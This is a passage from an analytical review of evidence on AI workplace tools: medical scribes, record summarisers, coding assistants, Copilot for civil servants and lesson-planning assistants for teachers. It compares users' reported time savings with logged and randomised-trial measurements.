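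The study's main weakness is that it did not assign scribes at random, though adopters and non-adopters mostly followed similar trends before adoption. Its estimates are most reliable for the first five months, and its outcomes did not include strain.

A more recent study, *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), also found a small fall in median documentation time, along with longer notes. In the 14 emergency departments mentioned above, clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6.0 hours earlier for those they sent home. This can be a relief, but it doesn't necessarily mean they spent less time on the notes.

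### Larger effects from weaker designs

Some of the most impressive figures come from surveys of clinicians before and after they got a scribe. In Olson and colleagues' study of six health systems, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. This 13-point drop (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.7 points) is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

The study had no comparison group. Of the 451 clinicians who joined, 179 did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second. Abridge itself sent the surveys at five of the six systems, and the answers weren't anonymous. The follow-up questions about note-writing began with the words "With Abridge", which invited people to credit the product. The researchers did register their analysis in advance, and independent investigators carried it out.

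Burnout fell even further, by 21.2 percentage points, at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine* dates this drop to 84 days after clinicians started using a scribe, when 22% of the 873 users answered the survey. Gong and colleagues date it to 42 days, based on responses from 265 clinicians. They are probably right, because the response rate at 42 days was 30%, and 265 is 30% of 873.

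Burnout fell by 21 points among the users who answered, but 608 of the 873 users didn't. If burnout stayed the same among those 608, the fall across all users would be about six points. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the share of clinicians reporting good wellbeing in relation to their documentation rose by 30.7 points, but only 11% of users responded. The researchers say the results probably reflect the more enthusiastic users.

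### Why the figures differ

The table compares what different sources report about time.

| Source | How they measured time | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (DAX) | Users' estimates | No comparison group | 5 minutes per encounter |
| Olson and colleagues (Abridge) | Users' estimates | Same clinicians before | About 11 minutes a day of after-hours work |
| Tan and Heng (in-house scribe) | Observers | Same clinicians without it | 0.8 minutes per consultation |
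| Lukac and colleagues (Nabla) | Activity log | Randomised control group | 23 seconds per note |
| Lukac and colleagues (DAX) | Activity log | Randomised control group | 5 seconds per note (not significant) |
| Afshar and Baumann (Abridge) | Activity log | Those randomly assigned to start later | 22 minutes a day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues (three products) | Activity log | Clinicians without a scribe | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours |

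At Microsoft's rate of five minutes per patient, a scribe would save 80 minutes for a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight scheduled hours. The five-site average is 16 minutes, and even heavy users saved only 27. Epic's figure of 34 minutes a day at John Muir Health is much closer to these results and would be believable for a group of keen users.

Differences in how often clinicians used the scribes could account for much of the variation in time saved across the controlled studies, though the products and clinicians also differed. The saving was about six minutes a day with Nabla at UCLA, where doctors used it in under a third of visits, and 22 minutes in Wisconsin, where the median use rate was 71%. Heavy users at the five sites saved 27 minutes.

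The gap between Microsoft's figure and the trials is probably due mainly to differences in how time was measured. Doctors can misjudge how long their notes take. Providence (2025), a health system in the western United States, reported that clinicians it had randomly assigned to DAX estimated they were spending 51.7% less time on documentation. At UCLA, logs showed a 1.7% reduction with the same product. The doctors at Providence may have used it more, but that probably wouldn't explain a thirtyfold difference.

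Measured savings can also be inflated when doctors choose which visits to use a scribe for. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where doctors used DAX in 11% of eligible visits and spent 28% less time on documentation during those visits. They tended to use it for less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter, whose notes may have been quicker to write anyway. The 10% of users who used DAX most accounted for about 70% of the visits with a scribe, so the result mostly reflects a small group of frequent users.

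Studies without a control group can understate the time a scribe saves. At the five sites, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes in the raw averages, while other clinicians' time rose by about the same amount. A before-and-after study of adopters alone would have missed that rise. The raw averages also understate the fall, because they count some clinicians as adopters before they got the scribe.

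An AI scribe saves doctors less time if it replaces a human scribe. In another emergency department in the same review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Hospitals may still prefer the AI because it is cheaper. As UW Health expanded its use of Abridge, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and spending on those scribes fell by $4.4 million. None of the time studies measured how much work human scribes lost.

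### What the pooled evidence shows

In a meta-analysis of scribe studies, Gong and colleagues rated their confidence as moderate that scribes reduce task load, and as low that they reduce burnout or documentation time. Ratings for individual parts of task load ranged from moderate for effort to very low for mental demand.

For burnout, they combined three before-and-after studies, including those by Olson and colleagues and Mass General Brigham. The odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86), equivalent to 180 fewer people with burnout per 1,000. But none of the three studies had a control group, so something other than the scribes may have caused the drop. Combining the studies makes the estimate look more precise without ruling that out.

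Their estimate for work exhaustion has a better basis, because it includes both randomised trials. Exhaustion fell by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). The third study included tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, so it doesn't belong in an analysis of scribes. However, its result was close to the average, so removing it would probably change the size of the estimate very little.

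Gong and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which show the range of effects to expect at a new hospital. For exhaustion, the range was from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, so a hospital should expect some improvement but could see none. With only three studies, the range is bound to be wide.

The result for documentation time is the least informative. The combined estimate is a fall of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a fall of 1.10 to a rise of 0.61. It rests on two small before-and-after studies and excludes both randomised trials, so it is weak evidence that scribes may save no time. Gong and colleagues also used a cautious method that, with only two studies, makes the interval about six and a half times as wide as the conventional method would. *Beyond Time Saved* summarises another meta-analysis, which pooled 14 studies and found that documentation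 workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). Those studies were generally of low quality, and their results varied considerably.

### Why strain falls more clearly than time

Scribes may relieve strain in ways other than saving time. In the UCLA trial, the product that saved more time did not relieve more strain. Chance may partly explain this, since the trial could not rule out a 9% time saving for DAX, and the differences in strain between the two products were small. But the Wisconsin trial also found a clear fall in exhaustion, even though the change in after-hours work was uncertain.

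Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may value spending less time on documentation even if they use the time for other work, such as answering patients' messages or looking at test results. In their study, total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes and after-hours time by 3.1, which suggests that about ten minutes of the reduction came during scheduled hours, when clinicians are mostly seeing patients.

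In the Ontario simulation, the scribe removed the typing during the conversation but left doctors with more to do afterwards. In the Singapore study, clinicians looked at their patients more but finished no sooner. Listening, thinking and typing at once is tiring, so a clinician who no longer has to do it could feel better at the end of a day that is just as long. Ten participants interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described paying more attention to patients and feeling less stress and mental load.

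Unfinished notes may also burden clinicians when they aren't working on them. Mass General Brigham says that both the time spent writing notes and the anticipation of notes still to come contribute to burnout. A doctor with six unwritten notes has to remember six conversations until the evening. If the AI scribe has already drafted the notes, she doesn't have to rely on her memory, even if checking the drafts takes as long as writing them would have.

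A less flattering explanation is that questionnaire answers are easier to influence than logs. Doctors in a trial know whether they have a scribe. Those who volunteered because they wanted one may have rated their work more favourably once they got it, while those in the control group may have been disappointed. This could produce a fall in reported strain even if the scribe did nothing.

The Wisconsin results offer some evidence against general enthusiasm as the explanation for the fall in exhaustion. Enthusiasm should also have raised fulfilment, but fulfilment rose only slightly. The effect also did not fade noticeably over the trial, as excitement about a new tool might. But people expect a scribe to relieve exhaustion, so their expectations could have affected that score more than the fulfilment score.

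Scribes may also add a kind of strain that the questionnaires miss. Gong and colleagues found no study that used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI output. General task-load scores should capture some of this burden, but they can't show how much it offsets the relief of writing less.

Clinician turnover would be a stronger test of relief than clinicians' ratings of their week. Nearly all ten people interviewed in Wisconsin said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the scribe away, but they were frequent users describing a hypothetical loss. Trials of 238 people over two months and 66 people over six months are too small and too short to show whether a scribe changes how many resign.

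## When workers' reports and activity logs disagree

Many claims that an AI tool saves time are based only on what its users say. In the pilot study *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal used an AI assistant for five working days and rated how much time it saved them. The average rating was 4.27 out of 5, but it can't be converted into minutes, and the researchers had no other measure of time to compare it with.

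In several other studies, researchers asked users how much time they saved and also measured it. Users mostly reported larger savings than the researchers measured, though there are exceptions.

### Scribe users

In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues compared 252 doctors' opinions of an AI scribe made by Ambience with the doctors' activity logs. The doctors worked at the University of California San Francisco and had all chosen to use the scribe. About three months after they started, 86.5% said it reduced the time they spent on documentation (32.5% "significantly" and 54.0% "somewhat").

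As a group, the doctors were right that the time had fallen. Adopters' average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the scribe. Individual doctors' answers, however, were a poor guide to how their own time had changed. According to the researchers' model, a doctor whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction. The chance was only 43% for a doctor whose time had fallen by 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly as much as the average doctor had spent on documentation before using the scribe.

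The researchers found no statistically significant link between perceived and logged changes, but their data don't rule out a link. Their odds ratio implies that a doctor whose documentation time fell by ten minutes more per scheduled hour than another's had about 29% higher odds of giving a more favourable answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9% lower odds to 86% higher.

The survey and the logs also measured slightly different things. Survey respondents reported the scribe's effect on documentation time, while the change in the logs also included the effects of everything else that happened in those months. A doctor who had a run of complicated patients could correctly say that the scribe saved her time even though her total documentation time went up.

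Still, a hospital couldn't use these answers to decide which doctors should keep a scribe licence. The logs were more useful because they showed that doctors who had been slow at documentation saved the most time as they used the scribe more.

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found a wide gap between the savings clinicians reported and those recorded in activity logs. They followed 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who used Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. The survey covered all 79, but the published log results cover only the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes.

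| Measure | Group | Before | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 8 or more hours a week in the record system outside clinic hours | All 79 users | 32% | 8% |
| Reported 3 hours or fewer | All 79 users | 46% | 78% |
| Logged time in notes | 45 heavy users | 66.2 minutes a day | 52.6 minutes a day |
| Logged evening and weekend work | 45 heavy users | 27.5 minutes a day | 23.9 minutes a day (change not significant) |

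Logged time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, or more than an hour over a five-day week. But the "hours" that clinicians reported were in answer to a survey question about work outside clinic hours, so the closer comparison is with logged evening and weekend work, which fell by about 18 minutes a week. The average survey answer fell by nearly two hours a week, counting everyone in the top group as 8 hours and everyone else as the midpoint of their group.

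The difference in who was included probably makes this gap look too small, since heavy users should have saved more time than the rest. The difference in definitions has the opposite effect, because Epic's measure of evening work ignores anything a doctor does between 7 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. on a weekday. A doctor who finishes with her last patient at 4 p.m. and writes notes until 5:30 would report 90 minutes of work outside clinic hours, and Epic would record none. Some of the savings clinicians reported could have been real but occurred during the hours Epic's measure ignores.

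The Hawaii clinicians also rated themselves as better able to give patients their undivided attention, with the average rising from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. But the share of heavy users' patients who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully hardly changed, from 92.6% to 93.2%. That share was already so high that it had little room to rise.

Surveys and logs can also agree. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study at the University of California, Irvine, in which the logs of 167 doctors showed about 14% less documentation time a day, and the 65 doctors who answered a survey reported less mental demand and effort. But effort and time are different measures, so this agreement doesn't show that the doctors could have estimated their time savings correctly.

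### Summaries of patients' records

Epic sells a tool that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for clinicians. UCLA tested it in a 90-day randomised trial in early 2026. The trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes 284 outpatient clinicians, split evenly between using the tool and working as usual. Task load was the main outcome, and time was an exploratory one.

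Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, or about 20 seconds a day for a doctor who sees 16 patients. Yet it also reports that task load fell by 27.4 points on the 400-point scale, work exhaustion by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and overall burnout scores by 0.20 points.

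Users didn't like the tool much. Its net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who give it low marks, was −22. More than half of users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. The share who used it at least once a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%. The software produced 74,474 summaries automatically, and clinicians interacted with 21.5% of them in the first month and 10.5% in the third.

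Over the whole trial, clinicians with the tool interacted with 14.2% of the summaries, or about 10,600. That is little more than one per working day for each of the roughly 142 clinicians in the group. It is odd that such light use would produce about two-thirds of the relief that DAX did in UCLA's earlier trial of scribes. Perhaps clinicians opened summaries mainly for patients with long, confusing records, where the help mattered most, or read some without the software counting it as an interaction. Disappointment among the clinicians without the tool could also have widened the difference between the groups.

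Stanford researchers found a bigger mismatch with their own tool, MedAgentBrief, which drafts an account of a patient's hospital stay for the doctor to use in the discharge summary. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 with 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit. The tool, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, emailed the doctors new drafts every morning. They could ignore the drafts but used the text in 57% of the 384 discharges.

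According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, more than 65% of the doctors felt they had saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. In the logs, the median time spent in a discharge summary fell from 10.7 minutes before the pilot to 7.8 minutes during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven doctors had data from both periods, and two of them got slower.

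A doctor cannot save 15 minutes on a discharge summary that takes 10.7 minutes. However, April Liang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. The most likely reason for the difference is that doctors count the time they first spend reading the patient's notes, which they do in other parts of the record system. If so, the logs left out the work that a tool for condensing notes should shorten most.

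The Stanford doctors' average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) notes that the average fell below 1.33, the usual cutoff for burnout. But the pilot had no comparison group, only ten doctors completed the survey, and two of them became more exhausted.

*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports on a pilot in which GPT-4o summarised records available only as PDF files. The summaries did not clearly reduce clinicians' mental load, mainly because clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary incomplete in 45%. Some also preferred a different format.

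### Programmers

The best-known example of workers misjudging an AI tool comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. As Lobentanzer recounts, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

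For a task that takes an hour without AI, this means they expected to take 46 minutes with it, took 71, and afterwards believed they had taken 48.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. Lobentanzer also describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelance programmers built the same simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster but estimated their productivity gain at only about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, while METR's programmers worked on large projects they already knew well.

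METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work through a task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results alongside those of the first trial.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
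| From August 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results is statistically significant, and METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI would have made the most difference. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made it harder to recruit reluctant programmers.

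Timing the work had also become harder. A programmer might give a task to an agent, work on something else, and check the result an hour later. The task has then taken more than an hour by the clock but perhaps ten minutes of her attention. METR (2026) says that participants who worked this way found it difficult to report their time.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers, but it remains good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is helping them.

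The median respondent to a later METR survey, published in May 2026, reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) gives tentative reasons to doubt such large estimates. One is that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work. METR suspects that the staff had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which everyone worked on the same task with a randomly assigned AI model. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids asking anyone to give up AI, so it can show that one model is better than another but not how much time either saves compared with working unaided.

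### Civil servants

People often contrast two official reports on British civil servants' use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that 20,000 civil servants had saved an average of 26 minutes a day in a three-month trial. The figure came from the users' own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of its own pilot two months later. Its staff also said that Copilot saved them time, and most were satisfied with it. The department had people do sample tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and made more mistakes. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this.

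The two reports contradict each other less than headlines suggested. A civil servant who mostly summarises documents might well save 26 minutes a day, while one who mostly works in spreadsheets might lose time. An average of everyone's estimates can't show this difference, and it would be of little use to a hospital or school whose staff do a different mix of tasks. The question now affects far more people. In July 2026, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reported the tool's introduction across the health service.

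### Why the answers differ

The simplest explanation is that people are bad at judging time saved. A worker has to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without the tool, which she never saw. METR's programmers recorded their times as they worked, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without the tool, rather than misremembering how long it took. The Copilot freelancers erred in the opposite direction, so a buyer can't correct users' estimates by, say, halving them.

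The Stanford researchers prefer the explanation that revising a draft takes less effort than writing from scratch, and that the doctors mistook the lower effort for a saving in time. Liang's experience fits the idea that a tool can help without being faster. She didn't save much time, but one summary drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the family doctor needed to know about.

UCLA's chart-summary trial is the best evidence that AI tools reduce effort, because it had a randomised control group and found lower task load with almost no change in time. DAX had a similar effect in UCLA's scribe trial. This explanation also assumes that lower effort makes work seem shorter, which is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

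The Stanford pilot's scores give the theory only weak support. Average task load fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be chance, and three of the ten doctors reported a higher load. The researchers' account depends on a drop in effort that their questionnaire didn't clearly detect, though ten people are too few to show that effort stayed the same.

It's also possible that the workers are right and the logs are incomplete. The Stanford logs covered time in the discharge summary but apparently not the reading that comes first, and Epic's measure of evening work leaves out the late afternoon. Adler-Milstein and colleagues couldn't separate documentation from other record-keeping done after hours, which is when some doctors write most of their notes. This explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because researchers could often test it easily by adding up all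 the time a doctor spends in the record system. But it can't account for METR's first trial, where the programmers timed the whole task.

Finally, workers' hopes and desire to please could inflate their time estimates, as they could influence answers to the scribe trials' questionnaires. The Hawaii surveys weren't anonymous, and the low estimates from METR's staff suggest people's answers depend partly on what they expect.

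But hope can't easily explain the chart-summary trial, in which clinicians rated the product poorly and still reported a lower task load. It also doesn't fit all of the Hawaii results. Clinicians there rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.3 out of 20 before the scribe and 6.6 with it, while the share reporting burnout fell only from 59.5% to 50.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. People who wanted to please their employer would probably have exaggerated both improvements. The study included only 79 clinicians and used a crude burnout question, though, so it could have missed a real fall in burnout.

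These explanations can all be true at once, and their importance probably varies by tool. For software that drafts or summarises text, the strongest evidence is for relief from effort, which appeared in randomised trials. Misjudgement is the best explanation for METR's first trial. The Stanford gap may be mostly due to what the logs left out. If so, the doctors saved more time than the published figure, though probably less than they thought.

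### What to ask workers

A worker's own report is the right measure of strain, satisfaction and the wish to leave a job. Such reports are most reliable when workers don't have to estimate the tool's effect themselves. In UCLA's chart-summary trial, clinicians with and without the tool answered the same questions about their task load, and the researchers calculated the difference. The same approach works for time. A trial can ask every teacher when they stopped work yesterday, which they only have to remember. If it instead asks those with a planning tool how many hours it saves them each week, they have to guess how long they would have worked without it. Answers about yesterday may still be inaccurate, but if both groups make similar errors, these will mostly cancel out in the comparison.

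Researchers sometimes have no good alternative to asking workers how they spend their time. Teachers, for example, do much of their planning at home and on paper, where software doesn't record it, so research on their working time relies heavily on surveys and diaries. Direct observation can check these reports, but it is expensive and hard to do in people's homes.

Managers who treat reported time savings as spare capacity can assign more work than staff have time to do. If MedAgentBrief had saved ten minutes on each of the pilot's 384 discharges, as its users tended to believe, it would have saved doctors 64 hours in total. At 2.9 minutes each, the total would have been less than 19 hours. A hospital that used the first figure to assign more patients could give its doctors about 45 hours of work they had no time for. According to epocrates, the Stanford researchers warn that the benefit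 could disappear if hospitals respond by pushing doctors to see more patients. Adler-Milstein and colleagues see the same danger with scribes, because the doctors who feel relieved may not be the ones with time to spare.

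## Teachers: planning time, working hours and lesson quality

The best-known estimate of how much time AI saves teachers is 5.9 hours a week. It comes from *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey that the polling company Gallup ran with the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects. In Fortune (2025), a Gallup consultant suggested that the saving could help relieve burnout, but the report doesn't compare burnout between teachers who use AI and those who don't.

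Two randomised trials in English schools found savings of 25 and 49 minutes a week. These results differ from Gallup's figure mostly because the trials and Gallup's survey covered different work and different teachers. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to overestimates by the teachers Gallup surveyed.

### How Gallup reached 5.9 hours

Gallup surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers in March and April 2025. In that school year, 60% had used AI for work and 32% used it at least weekly. Gallup asked teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly whether it saved time, made no difference or took longer. Those who reported a difference estimated it in hours per week, to the nearest half hour.

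Gallup added up the answers for six tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, marking and feedback, analysing pupils' progress, and administration. It subtracted any hours that AI had added and discarded the most extreme estimates for each task. The net saving averaged 5.9 hours for weekly users and 2.9 hours for monthly users.

The report's subtitle includes the phrase "six weeks a year". Over a school year of 37.4 weeks, 5.9 hours a week comes to 221 hours, or about six of a teacher's contracted 37.5-hour weeks. But in earlier Gallup research, teachers reported working 50 hours a week on average, and at that rate 221 hours is less than four and a half weeks.

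Adding six rounded estimates can also inflate the total. Suppose AI saves a teacher ten minutes a week on each of six tasks, or one hour altogether. She may not want to enter zero for any of them because she has just said that AI saves her time, so she rounds each up to half an hour and her total becomes three hours. Gallup's removal of extreme answers wouldn't correct this, because half an hour is an ordinary answer.

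The 5.9-hour figure also applies only to the third of teachers who used AI most. The average saving across all teachers, including those who never used AI, was 1.7 hours a week in schools without an AI policy and 2.3 hours in schools with one. These averages work out to roughly three hours a week for each teacher who used AI.

Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes a later NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American teachers, in which 63% of those using AI for work said it saved them two hours a week or less. This is consistent with Gallup's average of three hours if a minority of users save much more.

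In a summer 2026 survey by Gallup and the foundation, 59% of educators had used AI in the previous school year, and 64% of these users said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,952 educators. Among AI users, 13% reported a lot more time for these parts of the job, 51% somewhat more, 29% no effect and 7% less.

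These answers can't be converted into hours, and they don't show that anyone's working week got shorter. A teacher who spends an hour less on paperwork and an hour more with pupils would answer "more time" but work the same hours. She might well consider that a better job. In the same survey, 85% of educators said that helping a student through something difficult made them feel they mattered a great deal, compared with 9% for paperwork.

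### The ChatGPT trial

In the first English trial, teachers recorded how long they spent preparing lessons, rather than estimating how much time AI had saved. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 259 science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds in 68 schools. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial. The Hg Foundation and the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on teaching in England, commissioned it.

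NFER randomly assigned whole schools, 34 to each group, which reduced the chance that AI-made worksheets would reach teachers in the comparison group. For ten weeks in the summer term of 2024, it asked teachers in one group to use ChatGPT as much as possible when preparing lessons, but let them decide when to use it. It also gave them an online guide to using ChatGPT. It asked teachers in the other group to avoid generative AI. Every teacher filled in an online diary each week.

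In weeks six to ten, after they had had time to learn the tool, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons in the study. This was 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the comparison group's average of 81.5 minutes.

This covers only part of a teacher's job. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, explain that the diaries recorded preparation only for science lessons with the two youngest year groups, which the average participant taught for about five hours a week. Teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of those lessons, and then mostly for one or two activities, such as writing a quiz or finding ideas for an exercise. Many science departments already had slides and other materials, so teachers often had little to write.

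To check quality, NFER asked teachers in both groups for examples of the materials they had made. A panel of science teachers who didn't know the trial's purpose ranked the examples, and NFER found no difference between the groups. This is fairly weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because teachers sent in fewer materials than NFER had hoped for and chose which ones to send, probably picking their better ones.

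Teachers saved more time if they were confident with technology or less confident in their subject. Those who used ChatGPT for more lessons and scored well on a quiz about using it also spent less time on preparation. Skill in using ChatGPT may explain some of these differences. For example, its usual writing style was too dense for many younger pupils, and teachers who adapted materials successfully tended to specify a reading age. Few teachers asked ChatGPT to revise its first answer.

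The versions of ChatGPT available in summer 2024 are long out of date and were poor at making diagrams, which science teachers often need. A newer model might save more time, but teachers would still have to check its output and have no reason to use it when last year's lesson was good enough.

### The Aila trial

The second trial tested Aila, a free assistant built for lesson planning by Oak National Academy, a publicly funded body that supplies curriculum materials to schools. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, which the teacher can refine with or without its help. Aila retrieves similar lessons from Oak's library to help write the new one. According to Oak's entry in a government register, Aila is intended to reduce teachers' workload and uses GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

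The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* describes NFER's ten-week trial in autumn 2025. The 464 participants taught children aged 7 to 11 in 108 schools. NFER encouraged a randomly chosen group to plan with Aila and told the others not to use it. This time the diaries covered preparation in all subjects.

Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, about 49 minutes (24%) less than the comparison group's 3 hours 19 minutes. Independent teachers assessed samples of both groups' materials and judged the Aila group's to be no worse. The foundation gave both trials' results a "high" security rating, its grade for how far a finding can be trusted.

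| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| When | Summer term 2024 | Autumn term 2025 |
| Preparation recorded | Science for two year groups | All subjects |
| Comparison group's use of AI | None | Any tool except Aila |
| Preparation without the tool | 81.5 minutes a week | 199 minutes a week |
| Saving | 25 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
| Share of lessons in which teachers used the tool | About a third | About 7% |

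Participants in the comparison group of the Aila trial could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, so the trial measured what Aila adds to the tools teachers already choose. The smaller percentage therefore doesn't show that Aila works less well than ChatGPT, and the saving compared with using no AI could be larger.

Another rule may have made Aila look better. NFER asked both groups not to look for new materials on Oak's website. The Aila group could still get lessons based on Oak's library through Aila, but the comparison group lost a free source that some of its teachers might normally have used.

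The saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used the tool. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% of them is fewer than two lessons. To save 49 minutes a week, Aila would have to save about 28 minutes on each of those lessons, but the comparison group spent an average of eight minutes preparing a lesson.

This is possible if teachers used Aila for lessons they would otherwise have planned from scratch, which can easily take an hour each. The foundation says that teachers who used Aila more saved more time. But teachers knew which group they were in and that the trial was about saving time, so some of the saving may have come from those with Aila working a little faster or rounding their diary entries down.

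Use declined over the ten weeks, and 19% of the Aila group never used it. The foundation thinks this is because Aila mainly helps teachers plan lessons from scratch, which they seldom needed to do. This explanation is more convincing because NFER, in its guidance for schools, required participants to expect to create at least some materials from scratch. Teachers at a school that buys in a complete set of lessons would probably use Aila even less.

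As in the ChatGPT trial, teachers who were less confident in their subject and those who were more confident with technology benefited most. New teachers also gained more. Some participants liked Aila for unfamiliar topics. Oak National Academy advertises that teachers have more confidence in Aila than in generic tools because it draws on Oak's checked materials, but many participants preferred other AI tools.

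Fewer than one in five participants felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. The Education Endowment Foundation suggests this is because many were already confident planners. The saving recorded in the diaries may also be hard to notice, since 49 minutes is less than 2% of a 50-hour working week. In the UCLA trial of the AI scribe DAX, by contrast, doctors reported relief although the logs showed almost no time saved.

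Oak, the developer, said at the launch that about 60 teachers in qualitative research had saved around three and a half hours a week on lesson planning (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*). That is more than four times the 49 minutes saved in the trial. It is also slightly more than the comparison group's total preparation time, so a typical participant could not have saved that much. The 60 teachers may have had more planning to do, or may have been keen early users, but a school should expect a saving much closer to the trial's.

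### Surveys and trials in the same units

Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours is 14 times the 25 minutes in the ChatGPT trial, but it covers more work. It includes marking, data analysis and administration, which the trial left out. Gallup also asked about a teacher's whole job, while the trial covered about five taught hours a week.

A rough calculation can remove both differences. Three of Gallup's six tasks involve making or adapting materials, the kind of work the trials measured. These three tasks account for about 60% of the monthly use that teachers reported across all six. If they also account for 60% of the time saved, weekly users saved about 3.6 hours on materials. For the ChatGPT trial, the calculation assumes that a full timetable has 20 taught hours and that the saving would be the same for every class.

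| Estimate | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|
| Gallup, weekly users, all six tasks | 5.9 |
| Gallup, weekly users, materials only (rough estimate) | 3.6 |
| ChatGPT trial, scaled up to 20 taught hours (rough estimate) | 1.7 |
| Aila trial, all subjects | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT trial, as measured | 0.4 |

On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the gap between Gallup and the ChatGPT trial comes from their difference in scope. The remaining gap is between 3.6 and 1.7 hours, a factor of about two. The scaling could be wrong in either direction, because exam classes may need more preparation than younger ones, but a teacher can often reuse a quiz made for another class.

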